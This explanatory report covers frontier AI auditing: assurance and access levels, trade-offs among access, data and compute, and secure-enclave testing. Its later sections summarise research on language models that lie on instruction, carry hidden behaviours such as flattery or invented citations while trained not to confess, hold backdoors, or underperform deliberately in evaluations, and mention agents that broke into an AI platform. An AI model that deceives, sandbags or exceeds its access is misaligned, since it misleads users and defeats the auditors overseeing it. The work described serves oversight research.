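# Auditing infrastructure for AI as a focus of technical governance work

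## What an AI audit has to establish, and what it needs

An AI audit is an independent check of an AI developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using information that the public cannot see. Auditing infrastructure consists of the technical tools and institutions that let outsiders do this, including secure ways to examine a model, methods for tracing how a developer used its computing chips, and bodies that decide who may act as an auditor. The subject mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose models perform within about a year of the best in existence, and especially those that keep their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) private. Outsiders have seen little of how these companies work internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed third-party assessment as of December 2025 and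 found that most evaluators had the same access to a model as its ordinary users.

Suppose a developer makes four statements about a new model:

- "We tested the model before we released it."
- "The model we tested is the one in use."
- "We trained it with less than a stated amount of compute."
- "We trained no other large model."

An auditor has to assess the four claims separately, because evidence for one may not support another. A company could print all four in one paragraph of a press release, and a reader might take them as a single assurance.

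The claim about testing concerns the past, so an auditor can check it against records of which version of the model the company tested, when, with which settings, and with what results. These records can be misleading, because a company can run a test five times and file only the best result. An auditor would therefore also want to rerun a sample of the tests and talk to the people who ran them.

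Even perfect test records would not show whether customers are using the model that the records describe. To check, the auditor has to compare the copy under examination with the live service, and repeat the comparison because the service changes. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) lists how third parties can confirm that they are evaluating the model they think they are as an unsolved part of independent oversight. "The same model" also needs a careful definition, because a developer can change how the product behaves without changing the weights, by relaxing a content filter or letting the model use a new tool.

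An auditor has to measure compute to check the claim about it. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and the total for a training run depends on how many chips the developer used, how fast they are, how long they ran and how much of their capacity the work took up. The auditor needs logs of all this and some reason to believe them. The auditor also needs a rule for which work to count. Technical experts can draw up several such rules, as Bucknall pointed out, and the choice may determine how many models a legal threshold covers and whether a developer has stayed within the limit.

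Unlike the other statements, the statement that there was no other large model is one an auditor cannot check from the declared model's files, even with access to all of them. The auditor needs a list of all the chips the developer owns or rents, and an account of what they were used for throughout the period.

### Audit, evaluation and technical AI governance

People in the field use the word "audit" for very different activities. In her talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen (2025), who leads a governance lab at a civil society organisation, explained that her team looked at probably hundreds of assessment efforts and sorted them by how specific the question was and how independent the assessor was. The questions ranged from open-ended probing for problems to whether a system meets a numerical threshold. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent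 audits of automated hiring tools against a set measure of bias, scores fairly high on both specificity and independence. That makes it good for comparing tools but poor at finding kinds of discrimination that nobody thought to measure. Bogen worried that a law requiring an "audit" without specifying the kind would produce a box-ticking exercise that everyone can point to.

Under the definition Brundage and colleagues propose for audits of frontier developers, a third party uses deep and secure access to non-public information to verify the developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

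In the usual narrow sense, an evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working attack code or whether it deceives its users. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation behind it. The narrow sense is more useful here because it distinguishes the test from the audit that draws on it. An auditor should also catch problems that no evaluation of the model would reveal, such as a developer keeping the weights on a badly guarded server or staff skipping the company's own release procedure.

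Many of the tools an auditor needs fall within technical AI governance. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) define the field as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. They exclude work that directly makes AI systems safer, unless it also helps someone govern them. They say the field can show where governance needs to intervene, give decision-makers better information, and supply the means to enforce rules or comply with them. Audit tools mostly do the last. One of the paper's examples is a method for evaluating a model robustly through its outputs alone, which would let third parties audit more thoroughly.

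The paper sorts its open problems into a grid. Along one side are six capacities that someone governing AI might want:

- assessment, the ability to evaluate systems and their effects;
- access, the ability to interact with systems and obtain information about them without unacceptable costs to privacy;
- verification, the ability to check claims about how a system came about and how it behaves;
- security, the protection of a system's parts against theft, tampering and unauthorised use;
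- operationalisation, the translation of principles and legal duties into concrete technical procedures;
- ecosystem monitoring, the study of how AI development as a whole is changing.

The four targets on the other side are data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. Operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring apply to all four together, and the other capacities apply to each one separately.

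The developer's four statements belong in different parts of this grid. The statement about testing requires assessment of models, and access so that outsiders can do some of the assessing. Whether the tested model is the one in use is a question of verification, on the border between models and deployment. The stated amount of compute falls under verification of compute, where the paper lists checking compute workloads as an open problem. Confirming that no other large model exists also requires checking workloads, along with a way to tell a training run from the other jobs on a cluster. Reuel and colleagues point out that a chip user can try to hide a run by adding noise to the pattern of work or splitting the run across several accounts, cloud providers or clusters. They know of no classification method that reliably withstands these tactics.

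Reuel and colleagues deliberately left organisational processes out of the grid as a target of their own, since the difficulties there are mostly not technical. That boundary is sensible for a research agenda, but an auditor cannot keep to it, because who approved a release and whether anybody was in a position to stop it are central questions for an audit. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to look at governance alongside models and computing hardware. Technical governance researchers could build much of an auditor's equipment, but part of the job would still be reading minutes and interviewing people.

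### From verifiable claims to audit tools

Current proposals for AI auditing date back to a workshop in April 2019 and the paper that came out of it a year later. AI companies had by then published many statements of ethical principle, but outsiders had no good way of telling whether the companies kept to them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued that developers should instead make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and argument. They acknowledged that this is a looser standard than mathematical proof. They compared it to air travel, where passengers trust the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that keep flying safe rather than an aircraft maker's publicity about safety.

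The 2020 paper divided the means of checking claims into institutions, software and hardware. Several of its ten recommendations would fit unchanged into a research plan today. It called for a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits, and for standards on audit trails in safety-critical uses of AI. It recommended that industry and academia develop security features for AI chips or settle how to use secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. It also recommended that at least one AI laboratory measure the compute used in a single project in great detail. Part of the motive was competition between developers, because a company that can verify its rivals are following good practice has less reason to cut corners.

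Two years later, *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared the institutional design of thirteen audit schemes, nearly all from the United States, in areas such as nursing homes, organic food, children's products and company accounts. The schemes differed in five ways: how the target and scope are chosen, how independent the auditor is, what special access and protection the auditor has, what professional standards apply, and what has to happen after the audit. Every scheme gave auditors some access to confidential information, through site visits, records or laboratory tests. People who investigated algorithms from outside often had no such access, and some faced legal threats. Facebook, for instance, sent a cease-and-desist order to researchers at New York University who were studying how it delivers advertisements.

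By convention, a company conducts a first-party audit of its own products, a contractual partner conducts or commissions a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit. But Raji and colleagues conclude that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from a company auditing itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and faces few consequences afterwards.

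*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 390 AI audit tools and drew on interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations. Nearly half of the tools dealt with standards, including statements of principle, checklists and documentation templates. Roughly another 120 measured performance. Only about a dozen gave auditors controlled access to a developer's models or data, and for-profit companies had built three quarters of those. Practitioners said that companies often omitted details such as how they had sampled their data or which version of a model was running. Some platforms also made auditors declare their purpose before granting access, which gives the platform a chance to prepare.

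The number of tools is a poor measure of their quality, and the catalogue consists mainly of English-language tools from Western organisations. Many of them target hiring software and social media platforms, and frontier models are a minor concern. Even with these limitations, the imbalance is large enough for the conclusion to hold. There was plenty of help for auditors who already had access to a system and very little for those still trying to get it.

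### Four levels of assurance

How much certainty an audit must provide depends on its purpose. A business deciding whether to buy a chatbot needs less than a government checking whether a rival state is keeping an agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit supports. The levels differ mainly in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, the auditor sees only a model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access adds the weights and the model's internal activity.

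| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems or training runs; concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
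| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; compute records; staff interviews | Sloppy safety practice; favourable results picked from a larger set; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any process | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs, given adequate compute accounting; changes that overturn earlier findings | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Several million dollars a year |
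| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs; secret systems without safeguards; selective disclosure | Evasion methods that expert designers have never met; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

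The levels in the table differ in what the auditor has to take for granted. At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes that the parts sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, the auditor still assumes that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. AAL-4 is meant to remain reliable even against a well-funded party that takes every chance to cheat. Its designers borrowed that aim from arms control, with cooperation between the United States and China in mind. AAL-4 relies heavily on attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which code it is running.

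Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can check only some of the developer's four statements. An AAL-1 auditor can read the company's account of its tests and run some of their own. An AAL-2 auditor can reproduce a sample of the company's tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure. They can also check the claim that the model under examination is the deployed one, by comparing the statistical signatures of the two. Claims about compute are harder to check. An AAL-2 auditor sees records of how the company allocated its chips, but Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower levels will have to take most claims about compute on trust. An AAL-2 audit cannot detect an undisclosed second model.

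The paper proposes AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. If every developer did exactly that, the public would still not know from an audit whether a company had trained another large model.

AAL-1 already exists in practice. The paper counts among its first examples a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of the developer Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In January 2026 the authors judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, so the bottom half of the table describes audits that no one has yet carried out.

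The cost estimates also warrant caution. The paper describes them as loose and very uncertain, and gives one figure for AAL-3 and AAL-4 together. AAL-4 seems unlikely to cost about as much as AAL-3, because it would involve several audit teams with no shared dependencies, continuous monitoring and the destructive testing of sample chips. The estimates for the lower levels are more reliable, because people already do roughly that kind of work. The paper's authors include some of these people, from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI models. They know the work, but they would also gain from a larger market for it.

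### Where a careful audit can still mislead

An auditor can reach a correct conclusion about one system and still leave readers with a false picture of the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. Developers run many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A company might, for example, have well-made filters and careful monitoring on its public service but store its weights where an intruder could copy them. An audit of the service would rightly be favourable, but a thief who took the weights could run the model without filters. The paper reports that at least two frontier companies have already had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

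*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes making the whole company the main unit of analysis. Raji and colleagues favour narrower audits, because they found that vague mandates produce results nobody can enforce and that no auditor could examine an entire large online platform alone. They would have an auditor ask whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, rather than ask "Is there bias?" Both approaches have merit, and they are partly compatible. Auditors can ask narrow questions in many parts of a company, and their reports can state plainly which parts they left out, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. However, there is no standard method yet for combining the answers into a verdict on the whole company. The paper calls for research on one, and until it exists, such a verdict will depend heavily on the lead auditor's judgement.

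It is harder still for a developer to show, or an auditor to establish, that nothing relevant was held back. This completeness problem predates AI. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of PricewaterhouseCoopers' monitoring methods, which found that the accounting firm's audits had missed several major violations. The analysis attributed this partly to managers who screened the information and interviews before the auditors got to them.

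Random checks can detect falsified records but not omitted ones. If a developer hands over a full set of training logs with one entry in every hundred falsified, an auditor who picks 300 entries at random and can recognise a false one has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. If every entry is accurate but the developer has left out a whole training run, the auditor will see no entries from that run even after reading the entire set. To detect the omission, the auditor needs an independent total to compare the logs against.

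Computing chips can provide such a total. In compute accounting, an auditor works out how much the chips could have done, subtracts the declared work, and asks how the remaining time was used. Brundage and colleagues propose other safeguards, including comparing public documents with private ones, protecting channels for whistleblowers, and rewarding employees who reveal what the company concealed. They also propose a rule from financial auditing, under which an auditor draws an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. This rule applies only when the company openly refuses, so it doesn't help if the auditor never suspects that a file exists. For the most serious omissions, the auditor therefore has to rely on physical evidence and insiders who talk.

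Giving auditors more access would help close these gaps, but it conflicts with security. The weights, training data and details of security systems that would settle most questions are also what thieves and hostile states most want. Reuel and colleagues accept that broad access to some systems may be incompatible with keeping them secure. Auditors can't be fully open either, because they have to hide their test questions from the developer, who could otherwise train a model to pass. In fields such as biosecurity, the questions and answers may themselves be too dangerous to publish.

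Miles Brundage, who led both the 2020 and the 2026 papers, co-founded AVERI, a non-profit research institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes one way to soften what he calls the "transparency-security tradeoff". A colleague of his has built BenchRisk, a method for grading the quality of benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to score their models. An auditor with inside access could apply BenchRisk to a company's private benchmarks and publicly vouch for their quality without revealing the questions.

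The grade tells the public something new while revealing very little about the company. But readers cannot repeat the work, so they have to trust the auditor instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the auditor is trustworthy. The auditor also holds confidential information, and may work for several developers at once, so each developer has to trust that nothing it shares will reach a competitor.

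## How much access, data and compute an auditor needs

Auditors and developers have long argued over how deeply outsiders may inspect a model. Besides access, auditors need enough queries to draw firm conclusions and enough computing power to analyse the answers. Researchers mostly studied these needs separately, so it remained unclear whether more of one could make up for less of another.

### What each level of access allows

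Black-box access shows an auditor only a model's outputs, but how much it includes varies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts access as black-box even when the auditor can switch off the safety filters, query a version of the model that was not trained to refuse requests, or read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. These extras help an auditor tell whether a model that gives no dangerous instructions is unable to produce them or is refusing to. They help much less with finding a backdoor, a fault that makes a model behave badly only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The auditor can find the trigger only by guessing or by chance, because there are far too many possible prompts to search.

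At its simplest, grey-box access lets an auditor see the probability that the model gave to each word it might have written next. The auditor can use these probabilities to estimate how often the model would choose a harmful answer, without asking the question hundreds of times and counting. Charnock and colleagues also class fine-tuning as grey-box access. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further, here on examples the auditor chooses. It can bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed, so it gives a better idea of the most a model can do.

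With white-box access, the auditor also sees the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next as the model processes a prompt. The auditor can also get gradients, which measure how the output would change if an input or internal value changed slightly. An auditor can use gradients to search for a prompt that defeats the safeguards, or overwrite activations partway through a computation to see whether a hidden ability appears. The developer can provide this access without handing over the weights by running the auditor's requests on its own servers and sending back the results.

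In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for deeper access at a time when outside testers often saw only a model's outputs. They held that black-box testing had proved unreliable at finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), that access to internals opened up many more methods, and that technical, legal and physical safeguards could protect the developer. Later that year, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur defended black-box access as the least an auditor should get. They argued that it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit, works the same way whatever is inside the model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions are largely compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient, and Cen and Alur ended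 by asking when an auditor needs more.

### Varying the three resources together

Cen returned to that question two years later in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), which simulated auditors with different resources and compared their performance. Each auditor was a probe, a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor may see of the audited model and returns a verdict. The researchers trained the probes on cases with known answers and scored them on held-out cases.

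They varied access, data and compute. Access (ℓ) started with the model's output alone (ℓ = 0), then added its raw scores or word probabilities, then its hidden layers one at a time, working back from the output towards the input. Data (n) was the number of queries, and compute (p) was the number of parameters in the probe. For every combination, they ran the probe 64 times with different random starting points and data. P(ℓ, n, p) is the best score that any of the probe designs reaches with those resources, and a level curve joins all the combinations with the same P, like a contour line on a map. Suppose P(ℓ₁, n₁, p) = P(ℓ₂, n₂, p), where the first auditor has more access and the second has more data. Then the second auditor's extra queries make up for having less access, and the two resources are fungible over that range. Where the curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access does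 not improve the score.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average prediction for one group of people and its average for another. The gap runs from 0 to 1. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into yes and no, on artificial data, and gave the probes between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Depending on the other resources, a larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap can be calculated entirely from the classifier's outputs. On this evidence, someone auditing a hiring tool under New York's Local Law 144 should ask for more test cases before asking to see inside the model.

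The second task was to catch a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to flip the answer while keeping the model's apparent confidence about the same. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this task. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

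Probes that saw only the classifier's yes or no stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. For probes with this extra access, more queries helped up to about 100 per classifier. Cen and Alur had listed as an advantage of black-box audits that their results reflect how a system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the developer passes on the system's real answers.

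The access the auditor needed in this experiment also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In a simpler version, the developer substituted the nearest input that had the opposite answer, without trying to match the model's confidence. The auditor could then detect the substitution from the raw score alone almost every time. A more capable developer might also forge the activations, which the experiment did not include.

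For the third task, detecting lies, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the training set, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is the name of a city", and the model has a separate instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model answered correctly when asked neutrally about the same statement. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes.

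| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| + word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| + hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| + five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than a probe with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. Deeper access added little beyond that first layer. More compute also made little difference. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035.

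Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On Mistral, 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored about the same (0.86) as 100 transcripts with a hidden layer (0.85), so an auditor could have used either. On Qwen, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers reached only 0.88, while 100 with one layer reached 0.98, so an access rule based on Mistral would have been wrong for Qwen.

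The experiment's design largely explains why Mistral also seemed to need its deeper layers more than the other models did. The researchers compressed each layer to 256 numbers so that small probes could read it. When they gave logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, the uncompressed layer nearest Mistral's output, its score rose from 0.971 to 0.994, slightly above the 0.992 it had scored with all six layers compressed.

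The probes scored much lower on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With all the data and full access, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, a user states a harmful purpose and the model picks a different multiple-choice answer from the one it normally gives. There the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than chance. For probes with access to hidden layers, extra training transcripts slightly worsened average performance on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise when a model had been instructed to deceive, rather than when it was lying. This failure to generalise may be the paper's most important result for real audits, because an auditor seldom has thousands of labelled examples of the deception they are looking for.

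All these scores are lower bounds, since an auditor with a better method could do more with the same resources. Probe size is also a narrow measure of compute, because a working auditor uses compute to run the model, generate attacks and fine-tune. The finding that compute adds little to lie detection doesn't apply to those uses. The classifiers in the first two tasks took five inputs and had three small hidden layers, so they were far simpler than a frontier model. The lie experiment used large language models, but only with benchmark transcripts and a single audit objective. Writing any of these figures into a standard would be a mistake. The broader finding that the right mix of resources depends on the question is more secure, because there is a clear reason why each resource helped or didn't in the two classifier tasks.

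### Looking for behaviour nobody has described

In all three tasks the auditor knew what to look for, but auditors often have to find out whether anything is wrong with a model at all. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in 2025 with an auditing game in which teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. The game is good evidence that deeper access can decide whether an audit succeeds. It is weaker evidence about the value of the weights alone, because the successful team also had the training data. With only a few teams, the result also depends on who was on each one.

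Automated auditors make larger comparisons possible. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), mostly at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, trained 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring a particular country, and was also trained not to confess it. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each version and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if another model judged that at least one guess described the hidden behaviour.

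With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It has the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, where the model may reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant. The improvement came when a second model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results together. The agent gained nothing from using the technique by hand. Two similar tools, one of which supplies the opening words of the model's reply, reached 51.6 and 53.2 per cent.

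White-box tools did worse than these, and one meant to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, which sometimes underused the tool, failed to separate signal from noise, or could not get from the evidence to a hypothesis. These results seem to contradict both the auditing game and the lie experiment, but the probes in the lie experiment were trained on labelled examples to detect lies in a model's activations, and the agent had no such examples. Access to internals helps most when an auditor already knows how to interpret them, and better agents may close some of this gap.

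The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When they used documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs. When they used example conversations and the stronger of two methods of training the model not to confess, most of the tool's advantage disappeared. A model that had developed an unwanted behaviour in ordinary training might be easier or harder to audit than either. The main figures may also be slightly too high, because the researchers refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models and because ten guesses give a considerable chance of being right by luck.

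Auditors can also use fine-tuning to find hidden behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method in which the auditor trains a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers. In controlled settings, this revealed hidden behaviours even when the auditor did not know the trigger and the training examples did not closely resemble the behaviour. The auditor would then not need to search through prompts for the trigger, which is what makes backdoors so hard to find. The method still needs to be compared with other auditing techniques, but it gives auditors a reason to ask for fine-tuning access even where a developer refuses to show them activations.

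### Developers' objections and the proposed access levels

Developers have grounds for caution about giving auditors access. Word probabilities can be enough to work out details of a model's size and architecture, and someone with activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct more, possibly including weights. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders have used even ordinary access to extract training data, which may include personal information, and to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A version without refusals could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Supervising an evaluation also takes staff time and can delay a release.

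Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage similar risks. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers, give evaluators accounts that expire, limit each person to what their task requires, log every file they open, and have them read the most sensitive documents on site. To reduce the burden on staff, they suggest common protocols and a single coordinator for the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues add that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive for the auditors to see directly. Secure enclaves might eventually let outsiders run deeper tests without seeing the weights.

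These measures should work well against carelessness and ordinary leaks. They seem weaker against an evaluator who carries know-how from one client to the next, or who reverse-engineers a model from probabilities they were allowed to see. A developer could cap the number of queries in response, but a cap would hurt the audit most under the shallow access that cautious developers prefer, because extra data helped most in the lie experiment when the auditor had no access to hidden layers. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. That argument is weak, because a company can volunteer for the assessments that burden it least.

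One proposal treats access as a combination of model access, information about the model, and time. Its three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, describe what the evaluator receives, whereas the AI Assurance Levels grade confidence in the result.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with filters on or off, versions without refusals, and chain of thought | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Adds activations, gradients and direct access to the filters |
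| Information | System prompt, outline of training topics, details of safeguards, statements about internal tests | Adds methods of internal tests and settings for tools | Adds full test reports, a breakdown of training data and safety datasets |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or when the release depends on the result |

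The levels are an interpretation of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers who sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the word in detail. The figure of 20 business days comes from the Code.

Charnock and colleagues say that the different aspects of access don't appear to substitute for one another. For example, an evaluator with only black-box access may miss a backdoor even with the entire training set. They allow that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation. Goyal and colleagues are more optimistic about trading one resource for another, and their results support this in audits for fairness gaps and, on some models, for lies. In audits for manipulated answers, the results support Charnock and colleagues, since no number of queries made up for seeing only the yes-or-no answer. A developer and an auditor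 can therefore negotiate sensibly over resources once they agree on what to audit for, but a general right to "equivalent" access would be hard to define.

Practice has fallen short of even the lowest level. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved. Charnock and colleagues believe that frontier developers could offer AL2 now, and parts of it have precedents. OpenAI has previously given outsiders fine-tuning access and word probabilities. AL3 is more speculative. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for their value came from models whose weights anyone can download.

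## Testing a model without exposing its weights or the tests

A developer has good reason not to send a model's weights to an auditor. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to LLaMA, a language model still under development. The full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network, and Meta could not take them back. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the leak as an example of accidental exposure.

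Auditors have to keep their test questions secret too, because the questions could end up in the next model's training data, deliberately or by accident. An auditor who tests a model through the developer's ordinary online service sends the developer every question.

The three main ways to limit exposure of a model's weights or the tests are to run the tests in a secure enclave, have the developer prove the score mathematically, or let auditors work under supervision on the developer's premises. Only the enclave is designed to keep both the weights and the tests secret.

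### An audit inside a secure enclave

An enclave is designed so that its operator cannot read or alter its contents. This allows a model to be tested inside one without the model's owner or the tests' owner seeing the other's files. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a protocol for this, developed at the University of Cambridge.

1. The two sides agree on the code. They settle which program will put the questions to the model, how it will score the answers and what it will release at the end.
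2. Each side commits to its files. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal what the file contains. Publishing the fingerprint in advance is a cryptographic commitment, because a later substitution would show.
3. The enclave starts up and both sides check its attestation. The enclave creates a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message to it, and a private key that stays inside. The processor signs a statement of the software it has loaded, together with the public key. Each side compares the software with the version it approved and checks the signature against the chip vendor's own key.
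4. The developer encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the tests, so that only this enclave can open them. Both upload their files.
5. The program runs the tests in a sandbox, a closed-off compartment that stops malicious code in the model or the tests from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
6. The enclave releases a single overall result. A signed statement ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the tests, and goes into a public log.

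The attestation in the third step is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produces it. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes how attestation works on a server with an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI. The server uses keys that the manufacturers burned into the chips to show that its AMD processor and H100 are genuine and that both are running in confidential mode. The user also checks a fingerprint of the software against a published one.

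Releasing only one result limits how much of the model can leak. A percentage score with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,001 ≈ 9.97). The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, take up 32 billion bits, so even an audit program written to leak them could reveal almost nothing through one score. Full transcripts or activations could leak much more. If the auditor wanted those, the developer would want to inspect whatever leaves the enclave, and transcripts would reveal the tests to the developer.

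An attestation confirms that the approved program ran, but that program could still be harmful even if both sides approved it, so each side needs people who can read the other's code closely. The developer also chooses which model to upload, and could get a valid certificate for a copy that behaves better than the model customers use. Checking that the fingerprint matches the customers' model is a separate task. The enclave also doesn't hide the test from the model itself. Schnabl and colleagues mention research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and such a model could do the same inside an enclave.

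*Double Blind Evals* (2026) sets out a procedure in which one party rents the enclave and can therefore stop the audit by switching it off. If that party is the developer, it could abandon a run it expected to go badly, although it would have to guess because it couldn't see the answers. In the Cambridge protocol, the enclave publishes an attestation when it starts, so an audit that started but never produced results could at least leave a trace.

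### What the Cambridge prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, which ran on ordinary processors (CPUs) without access to the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run language models. They used the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, and compressed it from 16 bits per weight to 4 to make it fit. They then tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions; one that compares a model's summaries with reference texts; and ToxicChat, which measures how often a model produces toxic replies.

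| | Compressed model in the enclave | Compressed model on a CPU without an enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but by their own prices it costs about 48 times as much. The 21.7 figure compares the cost of the CPU without an enclave to that of the GPU.

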